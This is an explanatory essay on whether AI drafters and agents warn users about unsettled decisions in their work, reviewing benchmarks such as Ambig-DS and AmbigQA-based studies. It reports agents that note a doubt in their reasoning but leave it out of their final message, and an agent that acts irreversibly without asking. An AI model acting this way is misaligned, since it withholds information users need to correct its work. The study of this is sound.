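# Can a language model be trusted to flag the unclear decisions in its own draft?

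## Drafters, open decisions and warnings

A large language model is a computer program that, after training on a great deal of text, produces new text in response to instructions. People now give these models whole pieces of work, such as a staff policy, a data analysis or a working program. Many of the models run as agents, which means they can open files, run code and search the web in several steps before delivering anything. A drafter is a model that turns instructions, and any materials supplied with them, into a finished document, program, analysis or report.

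Instructions rarely settle everything a drafter must decide. An open decision is a point that the instructions and materials leave unsettled, and where a different choice would change the draft in a way that matters. A warning is a statement, delivered with the draft, that names an open decision and either explains how the drafter settled it or asks how to settle it. If the drafter settles an open decision without a warning, it makes a silent commitment. The recipient needs to know how far to rely on the warnings and what to conclude when a draft has none.

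### A manager's note becomes a policy

Suppose a manager asks a model to turn this line into an expenses policy: "Staff may claim meals on trips over five hours, with receipts for larger amounts."

The line probably looks clear to the manager, but whoever has to write the policy will find even the first word unclear. Do contractors count as staff? Do the five hours include the train ride, or only the time at the client's office? At what sum does an amount become "larger"? An employee who spends four hours with a client and two on trains gets a paid lunch only if travel time counts.

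The note does settle some points. For example, "over five hours" excludes a trip of exactly five. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003) quote a less careful requirement in their handbook on ambiguity, *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*. It says that a system uses its small display format "for up to 12 aircraft", which leaves unclear what should happen at exactly twelve.

The drafter has to write something at each of these points. In a prose policy, the drafter can copy the word "larger" and leave the accounts clerk to decide what it means. But software that checks expense claims must compare each amount with a number, so the drafter has to choose one. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, describe the same pressure on requirements engineers, who write down what a software system must do. An engineer who translates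 a customer's prose into a formal notation has to choose one meaning. Engineers often make that choice unconsciously, and an ambiguous sentence can become "unambiguously wrong".

The finished text shows none of this, so a reader can't tell from the text whether the finance department fixed a £25 limit years ago or the model made it up.

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) presents data-science tasks built around this problem. One task originally told an agent to predict a column named "count" in a bike-sharing dataset. The researchers renamed the column "val_1", added a decoy column "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and changed the instruction to "predict value". An agent that trains its model on the decoy can still deliver code that runs and a submission in the right format. Stoisser and colleagues call this outcome "unflagged misframing". The two columns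 are an example of a planted ambiguity, an open decision that researchers put into the instructions on purpose to check whether the drafter flags it.

### Four kinds of doubt

A drafter might report at least four different doubts about the expenses policy, and they need different remedies.

| Doubt | In the expenses policy | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: the request has several readings | "Trips over five hours" may or may not include travel time | An answer from the manager |
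| Underspecification: information is missing | The note contains no sum for "larger amounts" | An answer from the manager |
| An unknown fact | The drafter does not know the current tax-free meal allowance | A reference source |
| A possible mistake | A worked example in the policy may add up wrongly | A check of the work |

Ambiguity and underspecification matter most for warnings, because no amount of checking or looking up will reveal what the manager wanted.

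Ambiguity and underspecification are not always easy to separate. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of a request together with its context, so the same request can be underspecified in one setting and definite in another. For example, if the drafter also has a staff handbook that restricts "staff" to people on the payroll, the handbook settles whether contractors count. Berry and colleagues report that older writers on software requirements disagree about whether missing information counts as ambiguity. Those writers would also call "larger" vague, since it has borderline cases that studying the word cannot resolve. Whichever label applies, somebody has to ask the manager or guess.

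The list of open decisions can leave out choices between equally good options. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguous questions and gaps in a model's knowledge from "output variability", where several answers are equally good. Its example is a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. Drafting involves many such choices. The policy can put the receipts rule before or after the five-hour rule, for instance, and the model doesn't need to flag the order.

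Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that the usual prompting methods collect a single confidence figure at each step, which mixes doubt about the request with doubt about the work. An agent shopping for a user may report low confidence because the shop stocks many similar shirts, or because the user wrote "find me a shirt" and gave no size or colour. The agent can deal with the similar shirts by working carefully, but it needs to ask the user for the missing details. Matsnev therefore has the agent report separate numbers for its confidence that the next action is right and its uncertainty about whether the request is complete.

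The manager can learn little from a high overall confidence figure about whether her note was clear, even if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A drafter may have good reason to be sure of its grammar, arithmetic and tax rules, and still be wrong about contractors. Low confidence doesn't necessarily mean the note was unclear, either. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) notes that a model can be highly uncertain about an unambiguous request simply because the task is beyond it.

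Clarifying a question and measuring the model's uncertainty again can help show whether the uncertainty came from ambiguity or from missing knowledge. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) did this, using ten answers per question to compute uncertainty scores. Clarification reduced uncertainty most for questions labeled ambiguous and least for those where the model lacked knowledge. This supports the distinction, but the method requires a clarification, and the manager's drafter has none until it asks.

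### The same clause, three ways

Take the rule on receipts. With a silent commitment, the manager receives this sentence and nothing else:

> Employees must attach a receipt for any meal that costs more than £25.

A drafter that names its choice delivers the same sentence with a line underneath:

> Assumption: "larger amounts" means more than £25 per meal.

A drafter that invites correction goes further:

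> Your note doesn't give a figure for "larger amounts", so I guessed £25 per meal. What limit do you want, and should it apply per meal or per day?

The policy clause is identical in all three deliveries, and £25 is equally likely to be right in each. The bare sentence gives a busy manager no reason to stop. The stated assumption lets her object, but only if she realises the number was hers to choose, and she might well think it came from a company rule. The question makes clear that the choice is hers and takes her perhaps a minute to answer. Both the assumption and the question count as warnings.

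A warning that arrives with the draft is early enough here, because the manager can change the limit before anyone relies on it. When an agent has already acted, a warning can come too late. She and her colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets. Noting the assumption afterwards would not recover the money, and they conclude that the agent should have shown the user the pending requests and asked.

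### Counting warnings

Suppose that a careful colleague goes through the manager's note and finds the three open decisions above, plus ten points that the note settles. The drafter warns about the receipt limit and about contractors but misses travel time. It also asks whether the policy should cover meals and whether five hours is the minimum, both of which the manager had already written down. Two measures describe this performance:

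- Recall = open decisions that the drafter flags ÷ all open decisions = 2/3, or about 67%.
- False-warning rate = settled decisions that the drafter flags as open ÷ all settled decisions = 2/10, or 20%.

Neither figure is much use alone, because a drafter that flags every point scores 100% on both.

Published experiments often count whole tasks, while this example counts decisions. Matsnev labels each task as underspecified or complete and records whether the agent asked for clarification at any step. Recall is the share of underspecified tasks in which it asked. This measure is easy to compute but can give too much credit. An agent that asks about the price of the shirt when the size is missing is still counted as successful, as is a drafter that raised only one of the three open decisions in the expenses note. Stoisser and colleagues also count any question as asking, though they separately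 sort the questions by topic.

Real instructions pose a harder problem, because nobody has a complete list of their open decisions from which to calculate the share a model flagged. Berry and colleagues discuss a test in which ten people each interpret the same sentence, and any disagreement reveals an ambiguity. Agreement is weaker evidence that the sentence is clear, since an eleventh person may read it differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting ambiguities themselves, but they then test only the gaps they thought to make. Stoisser and colleagues required each planted ambiguity to have at least two reasonable readings that were both still possible after checking the accompanying data. The choice between readings also had to affect something that a competent solver should decide, and the edit had to leave the rest of the task intact. In the expenses policy, the typeface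 would not qualify because it isn't relevant, and "staff" would not qualify if the materials included the handbook that defines it.

The last term, the trace, is the record of the drafter's reasoning, code and tool calls, as distinct from what it hands over. In the trace for the expenses policy, the drafter might note that the note it was given has no receipt limit, that £25 is common and that £25 will do. If only the £25 reaches the policy, the drafter has made a silent commitment, even if the trace records the doubt in full. When Stoisser and colleagues audited their agents, they found traces that mentioned the ambiguity, but the final answers hardly ever did.

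### From the open decision to the reader

The manager will learn that travel time was an open decision only if the drafter notices this, judges it worth mentioning and writes it in the report, and she then reads it. The warning can fail at each step for a different reason.

A language model counts as noticing an ambiguity if a second interpretation appears in its trace or if it can give one when asked. It may still not warn the reader. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models recognised ambiguity in questions when prompted to analyse them, but rarely asked for clarification when prompted to answer them.

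A drafter has to judge whether a point is worth mentioning, and is sometimes right to keep quiet. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long agent tasks with information removed, classes a gap as benign if the agent can infer what is missing, and recommends asking only when the information is worth the interruption. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that the context that might be relevant to a request is endless, so an agent must select which gaps to pursue. In Matsnev's system, the judgement is a single number, the model's rating of the request's incompleteness from 0 to 1. Once the rating reaches a fixed threshold, the software replaces the planned action with a request for clarification. If the threshold is too high, the agent stays silent about gaps it has already noticed.

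The drafter can still leave out a doubt that passes this test when it condenses hours of work into a short report. Even if the report includes the warning, it can be ninth in a list of assumptions that the manager never opens.

The losses at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a draft contains ten open decisions. The drafter notices eight, considers four of those worth mentioning and writes three into its report, and the manager reads two. Recall is 30%, because it counts what the drafter reported, but the manager learns of only 20% of the decisions. Improving one step helps only to the extent that the additional decisions also get through the later steps.

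### Human readers who choose without noticing

People failed at the first step long before language models existed. Berry and colleagues call this failure unrecognized or unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader assumes that the first meaning that comes to mind is the only one. They cite the requirements specialist Don Gause, who listed it among the five most important sources of requirements failure, which also include unmanaged conflict and the lack of a clear problem statement.

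Their best example is a requirement to shut off a water tank's pumps if the water level remained above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The level varies continuously, so the requirement could refer to the mean level over those four seconds, the median, the root mean square (a kind of average that gives more weight to high values) or the minimum. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had assumed anything. Under this reading, if the tank has large, rapid waves, a brief dip below 100 metres is enough to keep the pumps running while the water is dangerously high. Berry and colleagues admit that they missed the ambiguity too, because the text they had read did not mention waves.

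A reader's confidence does not show that a passage is clear. *TAPHSIR* (2022), which presents a tool for finding unclear pronouns in requirements, calls an ambiguity unacknowledged when readers interpret the text differently and each is confident in their own interpretation. Inspection meetings tend to catch the ambiguities that people argue about, but unacknowledged ones can pass into later stages of development.

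Kamsties and colleagues measured how often people notice ambiguities, in experiments with students at two German universities. Students detected 9% of the ambiguities in a requirements document while turning it into a formal model. Readers who used inspection techniques that specified which kinds of ambiguity to look for detected between 18% and 25%. A checklist with only the question "is the requirement ambiguous?" does little good, they argue, because a reader who misses an ambiguity sees only one meaning. They also found that the students who built models interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly, so most of their choices did no harm.

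Requirements engineers could also resolve ambiguity by talking to people. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) observes that their methods for handling ambiguity rely on a person who can clarify and negotiate, which limits their use where a model generates the code automatically. The manager with the expenses note is still available and could settle all three questions in a minute, if the drafter raises them.

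## Whether a drafter notices an open decision and says so

A drafter that misses an open decision needs a different remedy from one that notices it but doesn't report it. An instruction to report every doubt may be enough when the drafter has noticed the decision, but it won't help when the drafter sees only one reading of "trips over five hours" and so has no doubt to report.

Researchers can compare the drafter's trace with its final message to tell whether it missed an open decision or noticed one and didn't say so. A trace that mentions no second interpretation is weaker evidence than one that does, because a model may not write down everything that influences its output.

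### Two columns and no way to choose

*Ambig-DS*, published by Stoisser and colleagues in May 2026, is the set of data-science tasks that includes the bike-sharing example. Every task has a clear version and an ambiguous one. In 51 of the pairs, the ambiguous version leaves open which column the agent should predict (the target). In another 61, it leaves open the metric, the formula that turns predictions into a score. Both versions keep the original scoring, so if an agent scores lower on the ambiguous version, the missing information is the likely cause.

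The target tasks only work if an agent can't find the true column by inspecting the data. The researchers therefore gave each decoy the same values as the true column in a different order, then added random noise until the rest of the table predicted both columns about equally well. In seven of the 51 tasks, the match was still only rough. To check the result, they tried to identify the true column with three statistical methods and three that used language models. The best method was right in 63% of tasks. With only 51 tasks, that is consistent with chance, so an agent that settles on one column is guessing, whatever reasons it gives.

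Five models worked on the tasks as agents: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. For the target tasks, each agent received a prompt that described its role as a data scientist and the task, with instructions to run code and save a file of predictions. In this main condition, the agents were not asked for questions or assumptions, but they could include some in their closing message.

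The rate at which agents predicted a wrong target ranged from 39% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 63% for GPT-5.4, with Gemini 3 Flash at 43%, GPT-5.4 Nano at 47% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 59%. These rates exclude lucky guesses. Gemini 3 Flash also picked the true target in 43% of runs, and users in those runs had no better idea that the agent had been guessing.

GPT-5.4 chose the true target in only 27% of runs, below the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates. An agent can do worse than chance by inventing a third target. On the bike-sharing task, Gemini 3 Flash decided that val_1 and val_2 were the counts of casual and registered riders, two columns from the original dataset, and trained its model on their sum. But val_1 was already the total rider count. The agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 on the clear version of the task to 0.692.

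Agents made this kind of mistake less often on the metric tasks, optimising for a wrong metric in 5% to 18% of ambiguous runs. One of these tasks is to predict which requests for pizza succeed, and its clear version explains that the score depends on how well the submitted probabilities rank the requests. Without that explanation, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340.

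Stoisser and colleagues also count as silent failures the runs in which an agent hardly tried, for instance by submitting the same prediction for every case. Including these runs brings the silent failure rate on the metric tasks to between 16% and 62%, but the higher figures are hard to attribute to ambiguity. GPT-5.4 Nano hardly tried in 49% of ambiguous runs, and in 46% when it could ask for the metric. Of the five models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 improved much when it could ask, from 21% to 5%.

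### What the agents wrote down and what they told the user

To find out whether the agents had noticed, the researchers had a language model read the traces and closing messages from the ambiguous runs. It sorted the traces by whether they stated the ambiguity outright (for example, "no target column is specified"), touched on it vaguely or ignored it. It sorted the closing messages by whether they invited correction, merely named the choice or didn't mention one. A message that invites correction might read "I assumed X; let me know if you wanted Y". The results for the target tasks, in percent of runs, were:

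| Model | Trace states the ambiguity | Trace touches on it | Message invites correction | Message only names the choice | Message mentions no choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 46 | 0 | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 28 | 4 | 65 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 44 | 0 | 12 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0 | 52 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Neither Gemini 3 Flash nor Claude Haiku 4.5 invited correction, but Gemini 3 Flash noticed the problem more often. It wrote in 64% of its traces that the target was unclear, yet never asked the user to confirm its choice. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 54% of traces contain no sign of the problem, and nearly all the rest contain only a vague aside. GPT-5.4's 4% amounts to about two runs, and no other model invited correction on either set of tasks.

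On the metric tasks, the models mostly failed to notice the open decision. No trace from any model stated outright that the metric was missing, and only Gemini 3 Flash touched on it, in 9% of runs. A missing metric may be easier to overlook than two unexplained columns in a table, because the agent has to type a column name into its code, whereas modelling software will usually run with a default metric.

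How many target runs were silent depends on what counts as a warning. If the agent has to invite the user to correct its choice, between 96% and 100% were silent. But some closing messages did name the choice, and a user who knows her data could object to "val_1" as soon as she reads it. If those messages also count as warnings, the silent share drops to 25% for Gemini 3 Flash and 30% for GPT-5.4, but only to 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

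The generous count is probably too high, because a drafter can report what it did without having noticed that it could have done something else. The category covers "I assumed that the target is val_1", which names an open decision, but also "I trained a model to predict val_1", which reads like a description of the task. On the metric tasks, 18% of GPT-5.4's closing messages named its choice, although none of its traces contained any sign that it saw a choice.

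### When there is no message at all

The data-science agents at least wrote a closing message. Some agents only act, for example by sending an email or changing a record through a tool, and may write nothing to the user.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents whose stored memory conflicts with a written procedure they are supposed to follow. Such a conflict is an open decision unless the instructions specify which source takes precedence. In 887 of 1,383 runs, the agent resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and in 876 of those it wrote no accompanying text. Across all runs, agents stated the conflict in 5.1%, stopped to ask in 5.9% and disclosed nothing in 89.0%.

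The paper attributes the silence to the response format, in which the tool call is the whole output. This can't be the full explanation, since in 70% of the runs that did produce text, the agent named neither the contradiction nor the source it had overruled. Nearly all the explicit notes about exceptions came from GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, which included one in 31 of the 79 baseline runs where it wrote any text. The other models were versions of Llama, an older family, so the 89% is weak evidence about current agents. The format problem should still apply to them, because software that passes on only the tool calls will lose every warning, however good the model is at noticing problems.

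### Letting the agent ask one question

In another condition of *Ambig-DS*, the agent could look at the data and then write either one question of up to 50 words or "NONE". A second model, which had the missing information, answered truthfully but told the agent only what it had asked about.

Wrong-target rates fell to 4% or less for Claude Haiku 4.5 and both Gemini models, and from 63% to 24% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's average score, which the ambiguity had cut from 0.61 to 0.32, recovered to 0.52. So the agents could mostly use the missing information once they had it. Stoisser and colleagues acknowledge that a real manager would be slower and vaguer than this answering model, but she would also tolerate more than one question.

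It is harder for an agent to ask only when it should. The researchers compared the permissive prompt just described with a conservative one, in which they told the agent to ask only if it couldn't solve the task from the prompt and the data, and warned it of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Each cell of this table gives the percentage of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked, followed by the percentage of clear tasks on which it asked.

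| Model | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Metric, permissive | Metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |

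Under the permissive prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions on every task, so it had perfect recall, but a user couldn't tell from its asking which tasks were unclear. On the clear target tasks, 88% of its questions were about style. On the clear metric tasks, Gemini 3 Flash mostly asked for help that the answering model wasn't allowed to give.

The conservative prompt did much better on the target tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the ambiguous ones and none of the clear ones. The same prompt nearly stopped the other four models from asking about a missing metric. GPT-5.4 asked on none of the ambiguous metric tasks and used a default on all of them. Gemini 3 Flash asked on 16%, and half of those questions were about something else. Prompt wording can change how often a model asks without making it any better at telling clear tasks from unclear ones.

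When the prompt raised the possibility of asking, Gemini 3.1 Pro spotted the gap in 70% of the metric tasks and raised no false alarms. In the earlier audit of the main condition, none of its traces contained even a vague remark about the metric, and Stoisser and colleagues conclude that the agents didn't recognise the gap. That may be right about those runs, but the model was able to notice the gap and didn't look for it until the prompt mentioned asking.

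These percentages come from an artificial situation. Real datasets seldom have two columns named "val_1" and "val_2", and real requests tend to leave several points open at once. With 51 and 61 tasks, one task shifts a result by about two percentage points. The researchers present the figures as a diagnosis of how agents fail and warn against reading them as failure rates for ordinary work.

### Judging a question and answering it

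Older models couldn't have given reliable warnings even with the right instructions. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, assembled about 12,000 queries covering eight kinds of ambiguity and asked models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation which queries were ambiguous. With the simplest prompt, Vicuna-13B got 51% of these yes-or-no judgements right. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped only marginally and seemed to make the smaller models overconfident.

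Slightly newer models do better when asked directly. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026), Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that people have marked as ambiguous or clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because different actresses played her in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Of the 1,000 questions, 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear. They gave each model every question twice, once asking for an answer and once asking whether the question was ambiguous.

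The table gives results for six of the models, in percent. The "clear questions called ambiguous" column is 100 minus the paper's reported accuracy on clear questions.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |
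| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

GPT-4.1 recognized three-quarters of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but it requested clarification on only about one in 300 when asked to answer them. Su and Cardie suspect that training causes this gap, because it rewards answers that people rate as helpful and gives models little reason to admit that a question is unclear.

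But the title overstates how well the models detected ambiguity. GPT-4.1 also flagged 52% of the clear questions as ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B flagged clear questions almost as often as ambiguous ones. Some of these false alarms may be real ambiguities that the annotators missed, but GPT-4.1 also flagged about half of the rewritten questions, which people had edited specifically to leave one reading. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged ambiguous questions about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. That difference is a better measure of what they could have told the user than their rates on ambiguous questions alone (75.5% and 54.8%).

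The test also had no category for a stated assumption. The grading model recorded only whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. "In the 1982 film, Annie was played by Aileen Quinn" would count as a plain answer, although it tells the reader which version the model picked. Some responses seem to have contained more than a plain answer. The grader found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions, and almost no clarifying questions or refusals, yet it classed only 91.7% as answers and nothing more. The paper doesn't explain the difference of about eight points.

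Su and Cardie repeated the test with passages from Wikipedia attached, and most models became even less likely to ask for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. When GPT-4o judged whether questions were ambiguous, it recognized 62% of the ambiguous ones with the passages, down from 80% without them. The passages gave the models material for an answer, but no information about which Annie the user meant. Drafters usually get supporting materials too, and one given a thick staff handbook might likewise flag fewer open decisions in the expenses policy.

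Compared with people, the models also tended to attribute ambiguity too often to two things sharing a name and too seldom to scope, meaning how much or which part of something a question covers. For example, a question about where fighting took place in the First World War has an unclear scope because the answer could be a continent or a single battlefield. "Staff" in the manager's note is unclear in much the same way.

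All ten models were old by the time the paper came out (*Ambig-DS* tested GPT-5.4 in the same month), so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a current drafter would behave. But Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same general pattern, overlooking missing metrics until its prompt mentioned asking questions.

### Research reports with stated assumptions

A long report has plenty of room for warnings. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined how research agents use that room. These agents search the web and academic literature in many steps, then write up their findings with citations.

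Wen and colleagues wanted the gaps in their test queries to resemble those people really leave, so they followed three junior researchers who used such an agent for two weeks and rephrased their queries until they were satisfied. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. The missing information was most often the scope, such as a period or a population (45% of the 176), followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). The team then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from the queries in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. When they applied this rewriting to the junior researchers' final queries, GPT-4o could barely distinguish the results from the real first queries.

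Each run was classed as Ask, Assume or Unaware. In an Ask run, the agent asked the user a question instead of answering. In an Assume run, it recognised that information was missing, stated an assumption and carried on. In an Unaware run, it showed no sign of having recognised that anything was missing. The table gives the percentages for queries with all three kinds of information removed.

| Agent | Benchmark | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
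|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
| | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

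As in *Ambig-DS*, the instructions didn't mention that a request might be unclear. Most runs were Unaware, except those of DR Tulu on DeepResearch Bench. The researchers had removed nearly everything that made these queries specific, so the gaps were unusually easy to see. When they removed only the scope, which is closer to what the manager left out of her note, GPT-5.4 asked in 1.7% of its ResearchQA runs and was Unaware in 93.1%.

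The classification doesn't fully separate noticing an open decision from saying so. The model that assigned the groups read the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer, so in some Assume runs the agent may have stated its assumption only in its reasoning. The model's labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 192 responses, but the readers used the same definitions.

Removing all three kinds of information from the queries lowered every agent's score on ResearchQA by at least 60%. The score measures how well a report covers what the original, complete query asked for. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited sources still supported the reports' claims about as well as before. One query asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up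 blood, and its score halved. A reader who checked that report's references would have had no reason to suspect that it dealt with the wrong patients.

### Why stated assumptions went with worse reports

Wen and colleagues also compared how much quality the Assume and Unaware runs lost under four conditions, one for each of three kinds of missing information and one for all three together. The Assume runs, which stated their assumptions, lost more in three of the four conditions.

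The researchers suggest that the reports that flagged a gap were worse because the two groups had different queries. An agent is more likely to notice a large gap than a small one, and large gaps do more damage whether or not the agent mentions them. If this selection effect explains the difference, the result doesn't show that flagging a gap makes a report worse.

Two of the paper's examples fit this account. One query asked how a drug works in "moderate-to-severe" eczema. DR Tulu scored full marks with or without those words because it discussed severe cases anyway, so there was hardly anything to notice. Another query asked about the trapping nets of a named species of fungus. When the name was replaced with "a fungus", DR Tulu said it would interpret the question in terms of two different systems. Stating its assumptions could not restore the species name, and its score fell from 0.75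 to 0.25.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 queries have small gaps and lose 10 points each, while the other 20 have large gaps and lose 40 each. The agent states an assumption for 15 of the queries with large gaps and 5 of those with small ones. The average loss is then 32.5 points in the Assume runs and about 12 in the Unaware runs, even though stating an assumption has no effect on any report.

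The score also doesn't measure the benefit that a stated assumption is supposed to bring, because it only compares the report with the complete query. If the reader of the fungus report sees that the agent covered two systems and neither is hers, she can send it back with the right name. An Unaware report with the same score doesn't prompt her to do this.

The data can't show whether selection explains the entire difference. Testing this would take an experiment in which the same agent answers the same query twice, once with an instruction to state its assumptions and once without, and the user can then respond. Until someone runs it, the finding is weak evidence against stating assumptions. It does suggest that readers should take a stated assumption seriously, because the request probably left out something important.

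### Seeing a gap without seeing its size

A drafter that asks about receipts may well believe it has covered everything that the expenses note leaves open.

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judge how much information is missing. Their test suite, MT-InfoSeek, appeared in August 2026 and contains 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Most of the problems have explicit rules, so the researchers can work out exactly which unknown facts the answer depends on. They define the degree of underspecification, *k*, as the smallest number of unknown facts that would settle the answer, whatever those facts turned out to be.

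They illustrate this with a guessing game. Suppose the hidden animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will always identify it, but knowing only two of these facts sometimes won't, so *k* is 3. A player who first asks about gills can stop if the answer is yes, because the animal must be the shark. If the answer is no, a player who stops there has to guess among the other three.

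Huang and colleagues found that models, including GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. But the models underestimated how many facts were missing, and their estimates got worse as that number grew. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. Telling them the correct number helped only a little, because they still struggled to work out which facts they needed. When they could ask one question at a time, they often stopped asking too soon.

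The models solved the logic problems once they had all the missing facts, so poor reasoning doesn't explain this, at least in those problems. *SWE-Clar* (2026) found something similar in coding agents that question a client about a software project. Once an agent had complete information about a requirement, it gave a wrong answer to a later question about that requirement in only 2.8% to 6.4% of cases, depending on the model, and a partly right answer in another 2.4% to 14.9%.

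A model can give a correct answer without noticing that information is missing. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier medical benchmark in which a mid-sized model answered roughly 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete information alone. They therefore judge a conversation by whether the model gathered enough facts to determine the answer, regardless of whether its answer was right. Similarly, a £25 limit in a drafted expenses policy may turn out to be what the manager wanted even if the model never noticed that the limit was undecided.

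The results are encouraging about whether a model notices an open decision, the first step in getting it to the reader. But one part of the test asks the model how much information is missing, which hints that some might be. *Ambig-DS* suggests that agents notice less when nobody mentions the possibility. The problems are also tidier than a manager's note, because in most of them the model picks from a fixed list of unknown facts, while a drafter has to think of the question about contractors by itself.

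In one result, models allowed the same total number of questions usually gathered enough information more often when they could read each answer before asking the next question than when they had to ask everything at once. This suggests a weakness in listing all the warnings at the end of a draft, because the list can't include questions that depend on the manager's answers. For example, if she says that contractors don't count as staff, the drafter may realise that it also needs to know about agency workers.

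### Asking for the list and scoring it

No published study appears to have run the obvious experiment, which is to plant ambiguities in a task, have a drafter complete it and list every unclear decision it made, and then score that list against the planted ambiguities. The experiments above measure whether an agent asks for clarification, mentions an assumption unprompted, or can classify a question as ambiguous.

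*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It tests agents that interview a customer and then build a tool for querying the customer's database. In one case study, the agent's written requirements included eleven entries for decisions the customer hadn't settled by the end of the conversation. The agent kept these separate from the agreed requirements and didn't treat its own suggested defaults as customer policy.

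The eleven entries did not count toward the agent's score, though, because the benchmark scores only known facts that the agent recovers from the customer. It excludes new open questions and the six decisions that the reference materials mark as unresolved. Some of the eleven entries also combine several questions. The case shows that an agent can produce such a list, but a single unscored example gives no estimate of recall, and there is no count of settled points that the agent wrongly listed as open.

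Suitable test material is starting to appear. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) collects gaps in descriptions of research ideas that would matter to anyone implementing them. Some are planted, and others come from GitHub issues and reproducibility reports. The real cases are especially useful because people ran into those gaps while doing the work, so researchers didn't have to guess what a drafter might overlook. Scoring would still need a rule for valid entries in the drafter's list that match nothing on the reference list, since a drafter may find an open decision that everyone else has missed.

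## How instructions change the number of warnings

Suppose someone ran that experiment on the manager's note, and the drafter listed twenty unclear decisions under one prompt and seven under another. The manager couldn't tell from the length of the lists whether the first prompt made the drafter search better for gaps or only made it more likely to mention any doubt.

### Sensitivity and threshold

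Signal detection theory, which engineers worked out for radar and psychologists later applied to perception, separates these two explanations. Imagine that a drafter has some amount of doubt about every decision it makes. Open decisions tend to get more doubt than settled ones, but the two groups overlap. The drafter warns whenever its doubt passes a threshold. Its sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average doubt in the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

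d′ = z(recall) − z(false-warning rate)

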